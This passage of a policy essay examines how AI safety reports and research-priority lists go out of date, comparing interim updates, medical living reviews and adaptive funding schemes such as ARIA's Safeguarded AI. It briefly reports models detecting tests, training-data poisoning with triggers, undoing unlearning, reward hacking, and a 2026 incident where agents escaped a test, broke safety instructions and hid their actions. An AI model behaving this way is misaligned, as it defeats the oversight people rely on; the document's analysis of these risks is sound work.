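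Evidence of anchoring would be a call that repeats a topic along with reasons that are no longer true. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call described reward hacking of human oversight as the concern that an AI system might trick human raters into giving it high scores. Since then, reasoning models have made cheating on automatic checks urgent too. If Coefficient Giving's next call covers only human raters, that would be a fairly clear case of anchoring. If the call keeps the heading but adds automatic checks, Coefficient Giving will have updated a topic that still matters.

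## Interim updates between full editions

A funder drafting a call for proposals nine months after a consensus document came out needs to know which parts still hold. An interim update, a shorter publication that revises part of a document before the next full edition, can help. The International AI Safety Report has tried two forms. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a late note to the January 2025 edition, and two Key Updates followed that autumn. The UN panel has since begun to publish short briefs between its yearly reports.

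### The note about o3

OpenAI announced its test results for o3 fifteen days after the evidence cutoff for the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio responded in a note near the front of the report, writing that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Until recently, many experts, including Bengio, had thought one of those tests was out of reach. He was more cautious about the consequences, because there was no public information about what o3 could do in real use and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks.

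Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that giving a model more computing power for each problem might overcome earlier limits. The extra computing makes models more expensive to use, but he pointed to DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that costs could fall. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January and the report came out the same month, so this part of the note was at most eleven days old at publication.

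The writers added footnotes referring readers to the note, rather than rewriting the chapters to match it. The footnotes appear in the key findings, the executive summary and the chapter on current capabilities. One is attached to the finding that future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, and another to the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on weak evidence or risk acting too late. The footnotes took little work, and they warn readers who open the report in the middle that a passage is older than the latest evidence.

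The note's weakness is that it relies on a company's early results for an unreleased model. OpenAI later released a different version of o3, so the December scores did not describe the product people could use. Bengio had made clear that the results were early and the model unreleased, which made the note less misleading.

### Two Key Updates

The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025, about eight and a half months after the full edition, and the second followed on 25 November. In the foreword to the first, the chair, Yoshua Bengio, wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". In an opinion piece the same day, he, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl wrote that reasoning models had been a recent development with uncertain implications in January, but by October were "background infrastructure" that millions of people used daily.

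The October update covers capabilities and five areas of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, the labour market, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. The January edition had no section on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for lasting personal relationships with their users. The November update covers technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk. Each update is less than a tenth as long as the January edition, counting references. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the 2026 edition has 220 pages.

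Clare and Prunkl were the lead writers of both updates and of the 2026 edition. Including the leads, 18 people wrote the first update and 13 the second, compared with 30 for the January edition. The government-nominated advisers gave technical feedback, as they had on the full report. The updates' acknowledgements list a few individuals who commented but, unlike those in the January edition, no companies or civil society groups as reviewers. The Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025) lists four Australian organisations from industry and civil society as contributors, so the review may have been wider than the acknowledgements suggest.

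The updates used the advisers already appointed for the 2026 edition and were partly a by-product of work on it, which kept their cost down. This method is harder to use in the months just after an edition comes out, when its writers have finished and nobody has recruited the next team.

### Old claims and new ones

The table compares claims in the January edition with what Bengio and colleagues wrote in the two updates.

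| Subject | January 2025 | Key Update |
|---|---|---|
| Source of recent gains | Mostly more computing power and data for training | October: mainly training in step-by-step reasoning, and more computing power per answer |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | o1 solves 41% | October: the best models solve over 60% |
| Long tasks | Agents struggle with work that takes many steps | October: 50% success on some coding tasks that take people over two hours |
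| Biological weapons | One company raised its risk rating from low to medium | October: three companies added safeguards because they could not rule out serious misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Models can do tasks of low and medium complexity | October: systems compete with top human teams, but are weak at full attacks without human guidance |
| Safety tests | Tests miss hazards because they differ from real use | October: some models can detect a test and change their behaviour, mostly in laboratory studies |
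| Bypassing safeguards | Attackers succeed with "low to moderate effort" | November: skilled attackers succeed about half the time when given ten attempts |
| Company safety frameworks | Companies are developing them | November: at least 12 companies have one, more than double the number in early 2025 |
| Watermarks on AI content | Moderately skilled people can usually get around them | November: fairly simple editing can still remove or forge them |

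The first row matters most for research. The January statement described earlier years accurately, but a reader who used it as a guide to 2025 would have kept looking for progress in the size of training runs. Bengio and colleagues did not adopt the opposite view, and they noted that developers had released the four models with the largest training runs in 2025.

Some new figures are less of an improvement than they seem. One analysis found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18% on similar coding tasks, so some models had probably memorised part of the test. The January and November claims about bypassing safeguards are also hard to compare. January's "low to moderate effort" is a judgement, while November's success rate over ten attempts is a measurement that developers report for their own models. That rate had been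 falling slightly, but the January judgement gives no baseline for it.

The updates also include evidence that should lower expectations. In October the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in a realistic simulation of customer service and 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm. Large experiments found that developers using AI completed 26% more tasks, but a small study found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools. Total employment and wages had changed little. An interim update that reported only new capabilities would have given funders a distorted picture.

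In November, Bengio and colleagues also reported that some attacks take little effort. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt, and some research suggests that the number hardly depends on the model's size. Attackers can undo "unlearning", a method of making a model forget dangerous knowledge, by retraining it on fewer than 100 examples.

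### How much time the updates saved

The main capability figures in the October update run to August 2025, so its newest evidence was about 1.5 months old at release, compared with 1.8 months for the January edition. The update therefore went from evidence to publication only slightly faster than the full report, and most of its benefit came from being published between editions.

The formula for the average age of a document's evidence, *c* + *I*/2, can include an update. As before, *c* is the age of the evidence at publication and *I* the interval between editions, in months. Let *t* be the time from the edition to the update, and *k* the age of the update's newest evidence at release. For a reader who consults the update as soon as it appears, the average age on the subjects it covers is:

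[*t*(*c* + *t*/2) + (*I* − *t*)(*k* + (*I* − *t*)/2)] / *I*

With *c* = 1.8, *I* = 12.2, *t* = 8.5 and *k* = 1.5, the average is 5.2 months, compared with 7.9 months without an update. An update halfway between the editions would have lowered it to 4.7 months, so October was a reasonable choice. If its evidence was equally fresh, the November update lowered the average for safeguards to about 6 months. It came out only ten weeks before the 2026 edition, so it had little time to be useful.

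Interim updates help only readers who know about them. A funder who downloads the January edition from arXiv will see the footnotes about o3 but no mention of the October update.

### After the 2026 edition

A press release from the International AI Safety Report (2025) presented the Key Updates as a general way to keep up with the pace of the field, which suggests that they could continue. The Australian government's pages on both updates, last revised on 1 June 2026, still describe them as the first and second of two since January 2025. This is weak evidence that no further update appeared in the four months after the February 2026 edition, since the department may have revised something else on the pages. If the 2025 timetable is repeated, the next update would be due around 20 October 2026.

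The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025) lets the UN panel issue "thematic briefs as it deems necessary", so it does not need a new mandate for each one. The panel also has to report on its work up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, but the sessions where it does so are for hearing views and need not include new evidence. The preliminary report is due to be updated progressively through the year, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

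The first brief came out on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and deals only with that attack and its implications. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a United Nations press release, gives the panel's two readings of the attack. The first is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities. The second, which the panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel adds that stopping this attack does not guarantee that people can reliably control agents today.

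A brief about one event can quickly fill a gap such as the one the 2026 Singapore Consensus left. This one came about eight months before the panel's next annual report is due. The panel published it as an advance unedited version, and its findings do not need UN approval, both of which save time. The panel also had more information than Bengio had for o3, because METR had published its investigation in August.

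But briefs of this kind are written in response to events, so the slow fall in the success rate of attacks on safeguards, for instance, would never have led to one. A single incident is also limited evidence about how common a problem is. The panel therefore compared the attack with wider research on agents and separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

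### What the updates left alone

The January edition had sections on 13 types of risk. The October update has corresponding sections for only four of them: cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks, loss of control, and the labour market. This narrower scope made it possible for a small team to finish the update, but readers cannot tell whether the writers checked the other nine and found nothing new or did not look at them. A short list of claims that the writers had checked and found unchanged would solve this with little extra work.

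Neither update had a section on bias, environmental effects, privacy or copyright, and Bengio and colleagues then dropped these topics from the 2026 edition. The International AI Safety Report's latest full treatment of them therefore rests on evidence from 5 December 2024 or earlier, which was at least 22 months old in October 2026. The UN panel has a wider scope and may cover some of them.

The November update also leaves societal resilience to the 2026 edition. It was sensible to wait with that edition so close, but a funder who used the update to see what had become more important would have missed societal resilience, the topic that rose most in the Singapore Consensus the following July.

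### Several texts on one subject

Each update adds a text that readers have to reconcile with the others. On 15 October, the same lead writers gave two accounts of the growth in agents' 50% time horizon. In the Key Update, it rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, and in the opinion piece, it rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. Both imply a doubling about every 4.4 months, but readers have to calculate this themselves to see that the accounts agree. The 2026 edition's figure is only about half an hour because it uses a stricter success rate, but readers could mistake it for a steep decline.

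Summaries by other people add more errors. The November update reports that at least 12 companies have published or announced safety frameworks, over half of them announced in 2025. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) misreports this as 12 companies publishing frameworks in 2025. An official who relied on the summary would overestimate how much happened that year.

Definitions can also change between documents. The January 2025 edition and the Singapore Consensus use "loss of control" only for cases where there is no clear way to regain it. The UN brief's wider definition covers any case in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which arguably includes the July attack. A reader who compares the brief with the Singapore group's sentence on current capabilities might conclude that the experts had changed their minds in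 two months, but much of the difference comes from the definitions. Bengio belongs to both groups, so they could easily have explained how their terms differ.

### Lists of priorities

The Key Updates revise evidence but do not rank research topics, though they can help people who do. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed evaluation awareness among the highlights of their update, nine months before the Singapore group made it a critical priority. A funder who read the update could have added the topic to a funding call that autumn, but would not have learned from it how much money to move or from where.

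The November update cites the 2025 Singapore Consensus as a source on gaps in the evidence about safeguards, but it does not revise the list. The Singapore group itself apparently published no interim update between May 2025 and July 2026, although its companion report on agents would have suited one. According to the contents list in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the companion report starts on page 62, after the main report's references, and has its own introduction. The organisers could have released it separately, as soon as it was ready, to developers who were already selling agents.

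A new ranking would have needed another slow round of agreement. The closest thing to an interim update of priorities came from a single organisation, UK AISI, when it revised the topics of its Challenge Fund. Bengio's note on o3 also called for urgent research on the safety implications of the new trends, but he was speaking for himself. An expert group could probably add a problem to its list without ranking it, because members would only have to agree that the problem is real and that researchers can start work on it. Removing or demoting a topic would still have to wait for a full edition, and until then funders would have a longer list but no more money.

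## Living documents and what it takes to keep one current

Interim updates leave the original text unchanged, so readers have to combine several publications themselves. A living document should save them that work, because its keepers commit to revising the text as evidence changes. When SCAI released the first Singapore list on 8 May 2025, it called the list a living document and said it continued to welcome views from researchers around the world. Officials at IMDA, which helped organise the meeting, went further in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's AI policy website. They wrote that the list would evolve as technologies changed and as governments, industry and civil society gave more feedback.

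### The Singapore promise in practice

SCAI and IMDA did not say in either announcement how often they would revise the list, who would decide on changes, or what would happen to the views people sent in. SCAI also appears not to have published a change log (a dated list of what changed) or any revision of the text before the second edition.

Between the editions, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, with IMDA's support, invited researchers, policy specialists and people from industry to a workshop, described in *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, to discuss which priorities remained urgent, which needed updating, and what the next version should emphasise. The workshop may well have influenced the second edition, since people from all three organisations contributed to that edition. But Bengio and colleagues, describing how they wrote it, credit the International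 AI Safety Report, other lists of research priorities, the steering committee and the conference participants. They do not mention the workshop or public comments, so someone who sent in a view in 2025 has no obvious way to find out what became of it.

Bengio and colleagues finally released the revision as a new edition, which they describe as an update of the first, and posted it on arXiv as a separate paper with its own number. When authors instead post a new version of the same paper, arXiv shows readers who open the old version that a newer one exists. Because the new edition is a separate paper, readers who follow an old reference to the 2025 list don't get that notice.

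For 14 months, "living" meant that the organisers were open to suggestions and later planned a second edition. A funder reading the list in early 2026 could not tell which statements anyone had checked since May 2025.

### How medical researchers keep a review alive

Medicine has the most developed method for living documents. It starts from the systematic review, in which a team searches for every study on a question, such as whether a drug shortens an illness, using a method that others can repeat, and summarises the results. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes such reviews, requires a team that calls its review living to monitor new research continually, include important new evidence immediately, and tell readers whether it has found any (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025, *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*). The team can update on a fixed schedule or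 whenever new evidence is likely to affect the conclusions.

Teams usually write their own rules for updating a review in a protocol before they start. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, the researchers planned to search every three months, number each version, highlight new evidence and date each update. For *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis*, the team also planned a check every three months, but would update the review only if the new information was likely to make a substantial difference, for example to the direction, size or precision of an effect. Otherwise they would spend the time on other reviews in the same project.

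The protocol for *Myokines as mediators of exercise-induced cognitive changes in older adults* names one author to manage the project and rerun the searches every six months. An author who leaves tries to find a replacement, and if that fails, the other authors choose one. The team committed to at least five years of updates, but may turn the living review back into an ordinary one if the evidence becomes fairly certain or the field slows down.

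A living guideline applies the same approach to advice on treatment. It resembles a list of research priorities more than a review does, because its authors have to decide what to recommend as well as what the evidence shows. The team behind Australia's living guidelines for COVID-19 kept a list of randomised trials, sorted by treatment, with the date and size of each. De Silva and colleagues later used that list to identify trials that Cochrane's reviews had missed.

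### How quickly reviews go out of date

Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, studied 100 reviews published from 1995 to 2005, each of a specific drug, device or procedure. The typical review covered 13 studies and about 2,700 participants. For each review, they looked for the first signal, in the numbers or the substance of new findings, that new evidence warranted an update. They then used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to estimate how long patients live and which can include cases where the event has not happened by the end of the study.

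They found a signal that an update was needed for 57 of the 100 reviews. The median survival was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6), so about half of such reviews would need an update within 5.5 years. But 23 had a signal within two years of publication. According to *Assessment of publication time in Campbell systematic reviews*, 7% were already out of date when they were published, and 11% had a signal within two years of the last search for studies. The 11% is lower than the 23% because the search comes before publication, so the two years end sooner.

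*Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* gives a median of eight months between search and publication across 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011. Nine in ten included the search date somewhere in the text, but fewer than half included it in the abstract, where a hurried reader would look.

Reviews go out of date sooner in fields where researchers publish a lot. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate of just under three years for such fields. The Singapore Consensus seems to go out of date even faster. Of the 23 topics compared between its two editions, the premise of six (about a quarter) had changed after 14 months. The medical reviews took two years to reach a similar share. The comparison is rough, because the 23 topics are not a random sample and a changed premise is easier to find than a signal that meets a formal definition.

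Most updates don't change a review's conclusions. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* covers 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010, and authors had updated 43% of them by June 2017. Among the 204 updated reviews that combined trial results for a main outcome, the conclusion changed in eight (about 4%). *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* gives a range of 3% to 9% from earlier studies, and says that Cochrane's old policy of updating every two years may have been too frequent for some reviews and too slow for others.

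It therefore makes sense to check a living document often but rewrite it rarely. Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues (2013), in *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*, used limited literature searches to judge which of 24 reviews needed a full update. Someone checking a list of AI research priorities could do the same with a short set of sources for each topic.

### How many living reviews stayed current

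The rules for living reviews are good, but most teams have not managed to follow them. Cochrane published 25 living reviews on COVID-19. When De Silva and colleagues examined them in June 2023, 13 had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four had been updated more than once. Six teams had announced a fixed schedule of updates every four to six months, and one kept to it.

For the 16 treatment and prevention reviews that were still officially living, De Silva and colleagues found 241 relevant trials. The reviews had dealt with 118 of them and listed four more as awaiting assessment, leaving 119 missing. The review teams could hardly have caught all of these, because 49 came out after a team had submitted its latest version to Cochrane and before Cochrane published it.

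The formula for the average age of evidence in an AI report, *c* + *I*/2, also applies to these reviews. The median time from search to publication was 152 days, so *c* is 5 months. For reviews that had updates, the median gap between versions was 410 days, so *I* is about 13.5 months. The average age is then roughly 11.7 months, though the two medians come from different sets of reviews. By comparison, the evidence in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which came with no promise of updates, averaged about eight months old, and the evidence that the first Singapore list inherited from it averaged 12 months.

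Six authors who had worked on 14 of the reviews between them described in interviews what went wrong. Funding ended, and doctors went back to their normal work as the pandemic eased. Cochrane also took longer to publish. It published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later came out that quickly. One author concluded that a living review was "just a review that's updated here and there".

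Some authors thought their conclusions were still right and needed no update, but they had no way to say so, and readers could not tell whether an unchanged review had been recently checked or abandoned. Twenty of the 25 reviews were still labelled as living when De Silva and colleagues looked, although seven of those had gone more than a year without an update.

COVID-19 may be an unusually hard case because so many trials appeared at once, but surveys that include other subjects give similar results. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* covers 76 living reviews, which had a median of two publications each, counting protocols and first versions. According to *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*, 42% of the reviews in that group that had a schedule had gone more than three times their planned interval without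 an update. None had a notice that the authors had stopped updating it.

Living reviews can work. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane review whose team searched for new evidence every month for two years and fully updated the review three times.

### Versioned documents about AI

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations from the US standards agency NIST, has clearer rules for revision than the Singapore Consensus. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and promised a formal review no later than 2028, version numbers that separate major changes from minor ones, and a table recording every change. The companion Playbook of suggested actions has a faster cycle, with staff reviewing comments twice a year. In July 2024 NIST responded to generative AI by publishing a separate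 profile on it and left the core framework unchanged.

The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT released in August 2024, is a living database. It began with 777 risks from 43 published frameworks, and that number of risks roughly doubled within a year. It can grow quickly because nobody has to agree that a new entry matters more than an old one. That also makes it less useful to funders, who have to choose between the entries.

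Song and colleagues drew on work by NIST and Slattery for the first Singapore list. They could also have adopted NIST's practice of keeping text that changes slowly separate from text that changes quickly. That practice suits a list of research priorities, since the reasons for a priority can change several times a year, while its place on the list might need to change only once.

### One priority as a living entry

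The table shows what such an entry could look like for research on open-weight models. Its premises come from the second Singapore edition, by Bengio and colleagues. The check dates, thresholds and approval rules are invented for illustration.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Priority | Develop safeguards for open-weight models that still work after someone retrains the model |
| Lasting reason | Anyone can download and alter these models, and the developer cannot recall them |
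| Premise 1 | The best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability |
| Premise 2 | The best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand several hundred steps of retraining |
| Last checked | July 2026, version 1.0 |
| Next check | October 2026, then every three months |
| Trigger A | The gap falls below 3 months or rises above 12 on a benchmark that the entry names |
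| Trigger B | An independent team reports a safeguard that withstands 10,000 steps of retraining |
| Trigger C | A developer releases an open-weight model after failing to rule out a high risk of biological misuse |
| Owner | One named researcher, with a named deputy |
| Approval | For a corrected figure, the owner and one other reader; for a new premise, a panel of five specialists; for a new rank or a removal, the full group at the next edition |
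| Expiry | After six months without a check, the entry carries a notice that it may be out of date |

An update trigger is an event or measurement chosen in advance to start a revision. Bengio and colleagues recommend that AI developers do something similar by defining measurable risk thresholds and taking a specific action when a system crosses one. Trigger C is based on their warning that some developers are close to releasing open-weight models about as capable as those for which other companies could no longer rule out high biological risk.

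Suppose in October the owner compares models on the named benchmarks and finds a gap of eight months in mathematics and two in software engineering. Trigger A applies, so the owner drafts a new premise of "2 to 12 months". The panel approves it, and the owner publishes version 1.1 with the date and one line about the change. The priority and its rank don't change. The panel could add a note that the case for a higher rank is now stronger, for the full group to discuss at its next meeting.

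If no trigger applies, the owner changes only the date of the last check. This takes almost no work, and readers can then see that somebody checked the entry and found it still holds, which Cochrane could not tell its readers.

If the owner checks the premises every three months (*I* = 3) and each check takes a month to complete and publish (*c* = 1), the evidence behind them averages 2.5 months old. If the owner takes three times as long between checks as planned, as many medical teams did, the average rises to 5.5 months. That is still less than half the age of the evidence that the first Singapore list inherited, which was 12 months old. If the owner stops checking, the expiry notice warns readers within months.

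### Consent for each change

The value of a consensus document comes from the number and variety of people who agreed to its text. An owner who later edits the text attributes words to more than 100 experts who have not seen them. Asking all of them about every edit would bring back the months of delay that a living document is meant to avoid.

Participants could consent once to the rules for updating the document, instead of to each change. At the yearly meeting, they could agree on what triggers a revision and which changes the owner or the panel may make alone. The document would then state who approved each passage, so that readers don't mistake a panel's wording for the whole group's.

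This works less well when facts and priorities are hard to separate, as they often are. Each premise is there to support a priority, so an owner who rewrites enough premises can weaken a strong case without changing the ranking. For instance, participants from a company that releases open-weight models might object to a new figure for the gap as strongly as to a new rank. The panel should therefore include people who disagree about the topic, and any member should be able to send a change to the full group.

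Separating evidence updates from priority changes also limits how current a living entry can stay. During 2025 an owner could have added new evidence about evaluation awareness, but could not have made the topic a critical priority until the meeting in May 2026.

### Who does the work

Pilot teams for medical living reviews reported that authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on them, according to *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*. The second Singapore edition has 13 sections. At these rates, with one author per section, the total would be between about one hour and 416 hours a month, and the upper figure is the work of two to three full-time people. Finding the real figure would require keeping a few entries current as a trial.

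Experts may volunteer to keep a document current while its subject feels urgent, but the COVID-19 reviews show that they stop when other work returns. The keeper of a living document therefore needs to pay the owners, or at least someone to do the searching. The Singapore Consensus already has a secretariat of seven people from IMDA, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. They could run the schedule, remind owners and publish new versions, leaving the judgements to the researchers.

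Software could do part of the searching. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* planned to test whether a language model could pick out relevant studies. Medical researchers can search large databases of published trials, but a lot of the evidence about AI is in company reports, blog posts and news stories, which are harder to search in a repeatable way.

The keeper can also reduce the work by maintaining living entries only for the five or six topics whose premises go out of date fastest, and leave the rest for the yearly edition. Topics such as guaranteed safety by design depend little on this year's models, so they gain almost nothing from a check every three months.

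### Frequent edits and early results

A document that changes every few months is awkward to cite. A funder's call for proposals may cite a sentence that has changed by the time an applicant opens the link. Numbered versions solve this if the keeper never deletes the old ones. The call can cite version 1.0, and the applicant can read that version and see what has changed since. Butler and colleagues' example suggests that a team can check every month without producing a new version each time.

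Updating a living document quickly can also make it less accurate. In medicine, trials with positive results tend to come out sooner than trials without them, so a review that adds each result immediately can be too optimistic for a while. Similarly, AI developers publish their own test scores on the day they announce a model, and independent results follow weeks or months later. An owner who updated an entry with OpenAI's first o3 scores in December 2024 would have described a version of o3 that the company did not release.

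Trigger B deals with this by requiring a report from an independent team. For triggers about danger, waiting for independent confirmation could be a mistake, because a late warning may do more harm than a false one. An owner could publish the developer's figure immediately, label it unconfirmed, and ask the panel to approve a new premise only after someone else has tested it.

### What triggers miss

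People can only name triggers for changes they can imagine. A trigger based on the 2026 section on secure evaluation infrastructure would have been about leaked or stolen secrets, so it would not have applied in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems.

A broader trigger for the whole list would have applied, such as starting a review whenever an AI system gains access to another organisation's computers without permission. Such a trigger is easy to write after the attack, but the next surprise may be of a different type. Triggers that depend on benchmarks can also fail. If all the leading models score close to full marks, the gap between open and closed models will appear to vanish even if it remains, so the owner has to check that the benchmark can still measure it.

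Scheduled checks help because they happen even when no trigger applies, but an owner who checks existing entries is still unlikely to notice a missing one. The myokine team planned for this with a yearly search for substances their review did not yet cover. The Singapore organisers similarly used a workshop to ask what the first list had missed. If the keepers published each suggestion with their decision and the reason for it, people whose suggestions were rejected could return with better evidence. Readers could also tell whether the experts had rejected a missing problem or nobody had raised it.

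## Funding designs that can change course

A funding scheme's ability to follow revised research priorities depends on when it accepts proposals, how it words its topics, how it pays, and how far researchers may depart from their plans. Designs that make it easier to change course usually take more staff time or leave researchers less certain of their income.

### Rolling calls and open questions

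A funding call with a single deadline can't support proposals on problems that emerge after it closes. In a rolling call, funders accept proposals continuously and review them in batches. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a rolling call on cybersecurity. According to the funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the current batch opened on 4 September 2026 and closes on 31 October, and applicants will get decisions on 30 November. They wait between one and three months, and later proposals join the next quarter's batch.

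Reviewers have to reconvene for every batch, and they can't compare a proposal with a better one that may arrive later. ARIA may fund nothing in a given batch, which keeps money for stronger proposals. It may also pause the call or close it early, so applicants can't be sure the call will still be open when they finish writing. A rolling call can also go out of date if nobody revises its topics.

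Topics last longer when a call states a problem and lets applicants choose the method or model. ARIA started the cybersecurity scheme on 20 May 2026 with a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), in which it asks which are the most ambitious security-critical systems that teams can verify now. Verifying software means proving mathematically that it does only what its specification allows. The answer will change as AI gets better at finding proofs, but the question can stay the same. The call is less open about method. Every team has to use formal proof, so the call would go out of date if formal proof turned out to be a poor way to defend software.

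Teams choose a new target every eight weeks. They build and verify a system for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one, and they spend the last week studying the results and picking the next target, which ARIA's staff must approve. A project running from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027 has time for eight cycles. If a team kept a target chosen in May 2026, the target would be 10.9 months old on average over the project (3.4 months before the start plus half of the 15-month project). Choosing a new target every cycle cuts the average to about a month, but teams spend an eighth of their time on review and retargeting, and ARIA's staff have to discuss every target with every team.

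### Staged payments and reserved money

A funder that pays in stages funds a small piece of work first, then decides whether to fund the rest. In 2025, ARIA offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals for a single £18 million award. ARIA could read the proposals before committing the larger sum, but the teams had to plan without knowing whether they would receive it.

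Funding a project in stages helps a funder change course only if someone asks at each review whether the research question still matters. The Alignment Project, for instance, uses milestones mainly to check that a team is following its original plan.

A funder can also hold back part of its budget for unforeseen problems. In May 2026, Nora Ammann, the director of ARIA's programme, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that one half of the programme was fully funded and the other still had money to allocate. She had not decided whether to open another call in 2027. ARIA may also give extra money to a cybersecurity team whose work becomes ready for intensive development partway through.

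While a funder holds money in reserve, researchers who could have used it go without. The reserve also becomes less useful as a programme nears its end. Safeguarded AI closes at the end of 2027, so money that ARIA released in the middle of that year would pay for about six months of work.

### How ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme that has changed course since it started. David Dalrymple, then its director, first set out the plan in February 2024 in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). He wanted to show that advanced AI could work in places like power grids under mathematical guarantees of safety. The guarantees would depend on a "gatekeeper", which ARIA (2025) described as AI built to identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. The programme had three parts: tools for modelling systems and checking proofs, machine learning to produce AI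 that could use those tools, and applications.

ARIA set aside £18 million, about 31% of the budget, for the machine learning. It opened the competition for this money on 25 June 2025 with a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (ARIA, 2025). One non-profit organisation would receive all of it and work from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Applicants had until 1 October to write a proposal of 30 to 50 pages covering their board, security and long-term finances as well as their research. They also had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA chose them.

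ARIA stopped the competition close to the deadline. Dalrymple explained why on 28 November in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop, and that he would probably fund none of the applicants. He had not thought of stopping the competition until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it in conversation. Dalrymple and the chief executive both agreed.

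| Part of the programme | Plan in mid-2025 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Assurance for the control of physical systems | Existing contracts unchanged, £18 million more, and a wider scope that includes software, hardware and groups of agents |
| Machine learning | One award of £18 million | Cancelled |
| Applications, first phase | Groundwork in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials | Projects run to their scheduled end, with extensions possible for a few |
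| Applications, second phase | A further call for physical applications | Dropped, followed by the £20 million cybersecurity call |

Dalrymple and Ammann both give AI progress as the reason for moving the £18 million, but the turn towards cybersecurity had other causes too. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. On the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA adds that it had hoped high-risk AI might not become openly available, but that this hope had proved wrong.

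These explanations come from the people who made the decision, and nobody can observe what the cancelled non-profit would have achieved. Dalrymple's doubts about funding anyone could also reflect weak applications, though he attributes them to the falling value of the work. Test results only partly support his forecast. Ready-made language models learned to write proven code without ARIA's money, but they still failed most tasks in two of the three programming languages tested. On a benchmark of 12,504 specifications cited in ARIA's 2026 call, they succeeded on 82% of tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in the third.

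Staging the funding made it easier for ARIA to change course, because the £18 million was still unspent. If ARIA had signed the award that winter, the money would have been tied up until the end of 2027. Freedom to change research directions within the project would not have been enough. ARIA had already encouraged applicants to list many directions and expect to drop most of them, but by the autumn the question was whether the organisation should exist at all.

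Applicants bore more of the burden. First-stage winners had at least received some money for their time, but the competition was open to everyone, and others had prepared proposals at their own expense.

Stopping was also much quicker than starting again. Ammann published the new plan in May 2026, and ARIA scheduled the first cybersecurity projects for 1 September, eleven months after the cancelled deadline. When it opened the next batch that month, it had still not announced the teams it had chosen. ARIA might have shortened this gap by naming an update trigger in the June 2025 call, such as a proof-writing benchmark score at which it would cancel the award, and deciding in advance where the money would go. Applicants would also have known the risk of cancellation.

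### Small grants in 48 hours

A funder risks little on a small grant, so it can decide quickly. ARIA offers individual teams up to £500,000 to explore new directions, according to ARIA's *Funding*. The best evidence on speed, however, comes from a scheme in medicine.

In April 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and others launched Fast Grants to fund COVID-19 research. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, it offered $10,000 to $500,000 to academic scientists already working on the disease, if the work could help within six months. In a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), the founders write that the application form took under half an hour. First-round decisions took 48 hours, and later rounds took up to two weeks because reviewers often had to examine earlier results. By their account, the US National Institutes of Health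 typically takes 200 to 600 days.

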